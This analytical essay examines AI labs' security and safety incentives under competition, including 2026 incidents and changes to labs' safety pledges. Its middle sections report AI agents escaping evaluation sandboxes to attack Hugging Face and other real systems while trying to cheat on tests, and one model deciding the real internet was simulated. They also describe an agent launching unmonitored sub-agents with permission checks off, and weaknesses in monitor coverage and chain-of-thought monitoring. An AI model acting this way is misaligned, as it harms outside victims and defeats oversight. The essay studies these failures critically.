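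The biggest gap in this record is thefts that nobody has found. Outsiders told OpenAI about the Hacktron break-in and Anthropic about the contractors. Anthropic itself noticed some of Cathedral's activity, and OpenAI's staff found the recording device. Unlike the startups, which wanted the labs to know what they had done, a spy who found the same flaws would have kept quiet.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore weak evidence of good security. Suppose none of five leading labs has had a confirmed theft in four years. Even if every theft became public, a risk of nearly 14% a year at each lab would still leave a 5% chance of this record. If only a quarter of thefts became public, a yearly risk of 56% would leave the same chance. The record would also fit a risk close to zero. For a lab that would lose $10 billion in a theft, the expected loss could therefore be anything from almost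 nothing to $1.4 billion a year, even with perfect reporting. That range is too wide to set a budget by.

These cases can't be soundly compared with breach rates in other industries. Breach statistics elsewhere mostly cover personal records, because privacy laws often require companies to report thefts of them. A lab's weights or research notes may contain no personal data. Leading labs are also so few that one more incident would change their rate a lot. A bank might face far more attempted fraud than an AI lab and still protect its most important assets much better.

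### Which safeguards would have been cheap?

The cases that a lab could have prevented cheaply are the most informative about incentives. The costs in this table are rough judgements, since none of the companies has published figures.

| Weakness | What might have helped | Probable cost | Who was most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera in OpenAI's executive conference room | A camera and regular searches for devices | Very low | OpenAI |
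| A route from OpenAI's public forum to employees' accounts | Stricter separation between the two, and testing of the connection | Low to moderate | OpenAI |
| Flaws in outside business software at Anthropic | Fewer connections, with access to less data | Moderate, because staff rely on the software | Anthropic, its employees and some customers |
| A key that contractors could use for other work | Limits on what each key can do, and alerts for unusual use | Low | Anthropic and the public |
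| Missing biological filters on the contractor platforms | A regular test that the filters work | Very low | The public |

An externality doesn't explain the first two weaknesses well, because OpenAI had the most to lose if somebody recorded its executives or copied its code, and a camera costs almost nothing to a company of its size. They seem more likely to have been oversights. Anthropic had included searches for hidden devices in its plans in 2024, so the idea was not obscure. In OpenAI's favour, its staff found the recorder within about two days, which suggests that they were already searching or were lucky.

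OpenAI may have excluded the forum from its bounty programme because it couldn't give people permission to attack another company's servers. But it could have arranged a test with Discourse's agreement. The exclusion left a route into OpenAI's own systems outside the programme meant to find such flaws, and real attackers ignore these limits. OpenAI's work with Hacktron now covers connections to outside services. This change followed an embarrassing demonstration, without a new law or any change in who would bear the loss.

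The speed of the repairs also suggests that the lapses came from misjudgment or rapid growth. OpenAI fixed its part of the Hacktron problem within a day, and Anthropic cut off both Cathedral and the contractors on the day it learned about them. A lab that had knowingly accepted these risks to save money would have had less reason to hurry. But the threat of publicity gave the labs a reason to act quickly in each case, and fixing one flaw costs much less than rebuilding a network.

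The missing filters fit the externality argument best. If a contractor had used an unfiltered model to help build a biological weapon, nearly all the harm would have fallen on people outside Anthropic. The company could have found the gap by sending one forbidden question through a contractor's account, yet the gap lasted for 11 months. The setting was a mistake, not a decision to save money, but incentives also affect how hard a company looks for mistakes. Anthropic would probably have noticed within days if the same setting had stopped it from charging customers.

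## Failures to contain and monitor models inside labs

Customers never see how a lab monitors its own models, so they don't complain when the monitoring fails. Control also uses researchers' time. If a new approval step takes each of 1,000 researchers 10 minutes a day, the lab loses the work of about 21 people. If the step prevents one serious accident every five years, managers will see only the lost time in most years, and they may not find out when it does prevent an accident.

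For similar reasons, labs tend to give their models more and more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine, and the company's developers get more done. Anthropic argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Teams notice right away when they become more productive, but they find it very hard to measure how the risk of a rare accident has changed.

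### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to have internet access. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

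The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they misunderstood OpenAI's scoring, and the break-in didn't improve their results.

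According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and misused an account on another service. They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

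The company had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected software service offline |
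| July 7 | Security tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June 27 decision, two weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered, although other staff had already seen it. The delay may also have made the later attack more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

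Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

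OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it had improved them with hindsight and the older version might have done worse. Still, a lab that wants to measure how well a model can hack has good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, but much less reason to leave the model unmonitored.

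### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. All six took place in or through a test environment run by the security company Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

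In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |
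| Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded that the internet was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually realised its mistake and stopped |

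The research model stopped attacking on its own, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. Mowshowitz cites this record against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model.

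Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own instructions had misled the models. It later withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. In further experiments, researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The incidents therefore resulted from both the open connection and the models' recklessness.

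### Gaps in everyday monitoring

Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed two lapses outside these tests. In one, contractor traffic had no biological-weapons filters for eleven months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The company reasons that someone building a weapon would need help repeatedly over several weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure, because a person stuck on a single step might need only one useful conversation.

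The other lapse involved agents with access to a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on the cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring system didn't cover those agents either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing.

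Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. But when it published the report, its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Where monitoring existed, it often covered little of what models did. Anthropic checked all the output of its models in common coding-agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in this other traffic. If the monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a harmful run of 100.

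Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the model writing down its real reasoning. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training could teach a model to hide it, so labs try to avoid doing so. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of several models. Mowshowitz quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes affected, including 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously thought it had removed almost all the sources of this error, but then found more. It believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

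### What the labs changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI is also building stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of network protection, and training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

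Anthropic paused its security tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A new system looks for attempts to escape, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

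It asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Before each test, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They should also tell the model which targets are off limits and monitor it in real time. Their instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than say it has no access, because that statement may be false.

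Anthropic had already made a large investment in security that year. In April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused work on most new product features. The effort covered model weights, customer data and internal systems, where a breach would hurt Anthropic itself. The company acknowledged that the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The externality argument predicts this pattern, though Anthropic may simply have thought that tests with fictional targets were harmless.

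In its August 31 statement, Anthropic also called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", meaning a way for labs to agree on how fast to advance. Anthropic said this would require coordination between government and industry but didn't propose a specific legal duty. OpenAI planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other labs to agree on safer testing practices. It also promised clearer rules for its own work with outside testers on when to stop a test and whom to notify after an incident.

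### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a request to Anthropic on August 10 for information about the July incidents. The company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed questions that it had not fully answered, including:

- How many times in the past year had a model used inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised environment, and whom had the company told?
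- Which internal systems could a compromised model reach?
- Had anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual activity before July 23, and who was responsible for checking the network logs?
- Had anyone warned the company about this kind of incident?
- What rules decided when staff had to inform company leaders, affected organisations and the government?

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now say the three incidents were the only ones. The discovery of the January case showed they weren't. Anthropic has since released the record of the Mythos 5 attack as well, which lets outsiders check its account of the model's reasoning.

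Whether there were earlier warnings matters most for judging incentives. If staff had asked for stricter checks and managers had refused because the checks would slow work down, the incidents would be strong evidence of under-investment. If nobody had thought of the problem, misjudgment would be a better explanation.

### Missing effort, ordinary error and unsolved problems

Lack of effort best explains why the incidents lasted so long. OpenAI had a suitable monitor but didn't run it on some of its most dangerous tests. Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. Neither measure needed a scientific breakthrough, although monitoring every test uses a lot of computing power.

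It's less clear why the labs didn't make the effort. Both protected the models they sold better than the ones they tested, which fits the idea that they neglect what customers can't see. But OpenAI's agents also took over part of the company's research infrastructure, so it had a selfish reason to watch them. OpenAI hasn't explained why staff let the test continue on June 27. They may have been reluctant to interrupt research or thought the activity was a minor technical problem.

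Anthropic's account of its training supports rapid growth as an explanation for such failures. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating. The freeze shows that the company was willing to accept a delay even without a public scandal. However, it had chosen to expand that quickly, and competition may have influenced the choice.

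Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. Irregular gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website, and somebody at Anthropic left old instructions in place on a sensitive cluster. Organisations without a product to sell make mistakes too. Between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and in ten runs they acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. The institute doesn't compete for customers, so competition may not be needed to explain similar decisions at the labs.

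Some of the problems have no known solution. OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and that reasoning later fooled one of its new monitors. More spending wouldn't necessarily have prevented either failure, but a lab can limit the damage with several independent defences.

Checking training environments for ways to cheat can make bad behaviour less likely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had released, did not behave as badly. Checking environments is therefore worth paying for, even though nobody knows how to guarantee alignment.

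### The penalty for looking

Disclosing incidents openly can make a lab look worse, as with security gradings. OpenAI had little room to keep quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its investigation. Anthropic had more choice, since the victims it reached hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic's disclosure brought bad publicity and demands from Congress, and Casar then used OpenAI's more detailed report to press Anthropic for a similar one.

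Even a candid lab chooses what to reveal. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August Risk Report with internal records. According to The Next Web, the model's review included the criticism that the company had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret.

A less thorough lab can stay out of the news without hiding anything. Anthropic's first search found harmful behaviour in about one run in 23,500. If another lab had the same failure rate and read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, it would have a 96% chance of finding no incidents, and could then truthfully say it knew of none.

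## Safety pledges, budgets and release decisions under competition

Managers set safety pledges, budgets and release dates deliberately and usually know what they are giving up, whereas break-ins and escapes mostly show what a lab overlooked. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company keeps the old versions online.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

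Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised that if a model became dangerous in specified ways, the company would put specified safeguards in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

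Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from service or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

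In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading lab should do. It kept this division in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic also changed some of the danger thresholds, so the rows below match only roughly.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4: what Anthropic will do alone | Version 3.4: what it recommends for the industry |
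|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe by small groups much more likely |
| Help expert teams make more advanced weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, to be defined later | Apply safeguards of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protection from well-resourced attackers, probably around RAND's SL4 |
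| Speed up AI research dramatically | At a minimum, security against theft by states | Research on stronger security, complete logs of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports | Around SL4, plus protection from malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards but didn't weaken any it already had. The biggest promise it gave up is in the last row. In 2025 the company promised that if a model greatly accelerated AI research, it would protect that model from theft by states, whereas now it promises to research how to provide such protection.

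In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched those research projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. The goals are part of a public "roadmap", which Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not consider a hard commitment. In explaining why it needs a roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is close to an admission that the company would do less safety work without some outside pressure, although it doesn't show how much less.

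### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or double the pace of progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, and it must then match or exceed their precautions. It also promises a significant effort to match any safeguard that a competitor has shown to be much better and that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

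In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Delay would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and models of racing predict that labs will cut corners there. A lab with a clear lead can wait with less risk of being overtaken, and a lab whose rivals are all taking precautions falls behind less by taking them too.

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had none. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If everyone knew what every lab was doing, the two rules might often give the same result. They differ most when nobody knows this, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in.

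The definition of "highly capable" matters for the same reason. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't meet the "dramatic acceleration" part of the definition if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because the easy ideas had run out, and AI brought it back up to the usual rate. AI would have doubled the pace of research, but the model wouldn't meet this part of the definition. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may continue without speeding up.

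Readers of version 3.0 also asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. Anthropic confirmed in the April version that it could, and wrote in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Any company is free to pause, so this adds little beyond a statement of intent.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Competition is Anthropic's main stated reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for a competitive disadvantage it expected, and had not yet been forced to choose between the pledge and its market position.

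The argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whichever lab overtakes it, and every lab has an interest in believing this about itself. In Gan's three-lab model, where all the labs are equally careful, restraint by one lab achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that bound all three. Stopping alone would probably do some good if Anthropic's rivals are about as careful as it is, but could do harm if they are much more reckless.

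Anthropic's announcement of the new policy gave other reasons. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, as RAND had said of SL5.

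Technical difficulty is a good explanation for not promising SL5. It is a weaker explanation for not promising SL4, which RAND considered hard but didn't call impossible. In 2025 Anthropic described the safeguards it then required as achievable with enough investment and planning, although it had not yet defined most of the higher ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

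Anthropic had given this warning, but broadened it over time. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. The third version made most of the stronger safeguards conditional from the start.

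Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz thought was oversimplified but not wrong.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were critical at first but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also say the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A lab without rivals would have had the same incentive.

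They still see a downside to dropping the pledge. Releasing a model in breach of it would have caused a scandal, and a real pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new disclosures. They argue that if Anthropic thinks the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

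### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

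Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It may also accept security below its own recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

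The argument is partly right. Suppose three labs have equally dangerous models and a thief tries to rob each of them once, with a 30% chance of success each time. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 66%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance still falls, but only to 53%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%. But if every lab used the others' security as its benchmark, all of them could meet the standard while none was well protected.

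Google also raised its recommended security in the same document, though it kept a way around the standard. It had previously recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could be misused to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google now adds background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team, simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents and a response team on call at all hours. The commentary describes the update as an improvement overall.

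In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level, and to protect such a model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" explicitly let cost limit security, and they do not require Meta to count outsiders' losses. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* described the replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new framework covers loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

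In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason for caution about the grades and the tone. The finding is easier to check, because the documents are public and Anthropic agrees that it changed its pledge. But it covers promises about pausing, and a company can weaken those while improving its day-to-day safeguards, as Google did with security.

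Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause development. According to the institute, these statements apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. No company has offered to stop before the others. We would expect this from labs that prefer a slower race but fear losing it, though a lab that doesn't expect an agreement could also take this position while giving up little.

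### Computing power, staff and time for tests

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of a safety budget in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly refused the team's requests.

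Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would have received 20 units over four years, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the end of that period, the team's share would be 0.5%.

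Leike's account supports the claim that commercial work crowds out safety research, but it is less clear that competition was the reason. OpenAI had a very popular product and too few chips, and a monopolist in that position might also have favoured its customers. Sutskever had also been on the board that briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which probably hurt the team's standing.

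Current figures on safety staffing and computing power are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai reported a team of more than ten people working on immediate product safety. The survey didn't ask what share of computing power went to safety, so Leike's complaint about computing power can't be compared with conditions today.

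OpenAI did mention in its answers that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. The money could pay for research that benefits everyone, which a company has little reason to fund. But OpenAI didn't say how much would go to resilience, and the money is separate from what the lab spends on guarding its own systems.

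In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5% to 10% of employees, including people in "security-adjacent" work. The current policy contains no such figure. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its new goals. Such a promise would be relatively cheap, and outsiders could check it more easily than a promise to make a strong argument.

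Testing time has fallen at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing the model o3 had less than a week before its planned release, while one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people familiar with the process, attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation plausibly makes standard tests more efficient, but it helps less when an outside expert is looking for a danger nobody has thought of.

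More recent answers suggest that outside testers get weeks at best. When the institute's survey asked for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release, two companies chose "more than two weeks" over the options of more than three or more than five. OpenAI also said that it was already using the model broadly inside the company before outsiders finished their tests, while another lab said it had waited for the results before doing so.

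Anthropic has relaxed one of its own testing deadlines. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, then extended the limit to six months. It said the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. The extension could be a sensible correction or a lowered standard, and a three-day breach is too small to be much evidence either way. Unlike in the o3 case, the stated reason did not involve rivals.

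### Releases that labs delayed or gave up

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). This is good evidence against the strongest form of the under-investment claim, because a lab loses sales and time when it delays a release, while most of the victims of a cyberattack would be outsiders.

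But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. Its models had broken into Hugging Face only a month earlier, and the US government had shown that it would intervene. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A lab that released a dangerous model too early could therefore expect to lose the sales anyway. If that risk persuaded OpenAI, its caution shows that the private incentive can change quickly when a government gets involved.

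Anthropic gave no safety reason for keeping back "Model 2", the internal-only model in its August risk report. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them.

Anthropic also uses Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't prevent theft or harm the model causes in internal use. It may also help the lab in a race, so keeping Model 2 internal is weak evidence of restraint. One analyst told Axios that if other labs slowed down while Anthropic continued internally, Anthropic would probably reach AGI first.

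Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it refused to let the US military use its model without restrictions. The company objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Most of the people it wanted to protect weren't its customers, so it bore the loss for others, although refusing may also have helped it recruit staff and win users. However, the institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships.

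### Hiring spies and warning investors

Labs have been more consistent about protecting themselves from spies. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, says that OpenAI keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 that includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the Superintelligence Lab.

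These measures suggest that labs don't neglect security altogether. The hiring took place while competition was intense, so competition doesn't reduce every kind of protection. None of the companies has disclosed what the measures cost. A former intelligence chief on a board or council may be as useful for winning government contracts as for countering espionage.

In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic warned investors about job applicants with false identities and said that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they are hired.

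A prospectus is useful evidence because a company that misleads investors can be sued. The warning makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's security standard excludes the insiders with the most access because the company overlooked the threat from insiders. But a company writes a prospectus for prospective shareholders, and harm to outsiders matters to them mainly if it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost sales. Investors can learn from the warning that spies might reduce the value of their shares, but it gives them no reason to pay for protecting anyone else.

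### Timing and stated motives

When a lab weakens a safeguard, critics often point out that a rival has just released a new model. This timing would be common even by chance. Suppose a lab has five rivals and each releases an important model every two months on average, at random times. A policy change unrelated to these releases would still have a 68% chance of coming within two weeks after one of them.

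Timing can also make a decision look more self-serving than it was. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it published a new policy without that threshold. This could look like an attempt to avoid the threshold's requirements, but those were only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it was managing the risk of misaligned models. It had just voluntarily published a report on much the same subject. The expensive requirements came at higher thresholds, so the vagueness Anthropic complained about is a reasonable explanation for dropping this one.

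What people at the labs say about their motives is more informative than the dates.

| Decision | Stated reason | Did anyone involved cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Careless rivals would take the lead, thresholds were vague, and some safeguards were too hard to build alone | Yes, the company did |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards, April 2025 | A rival might release a high-risk model without comparable ones | Yes, the company did |
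| Google allows comparisons with other labs, April 2026 | Some safeguards work well only if everyone adopts them | Yes, the company did |
| OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team, May 2024 | Leike said that products had come first | Not directly |
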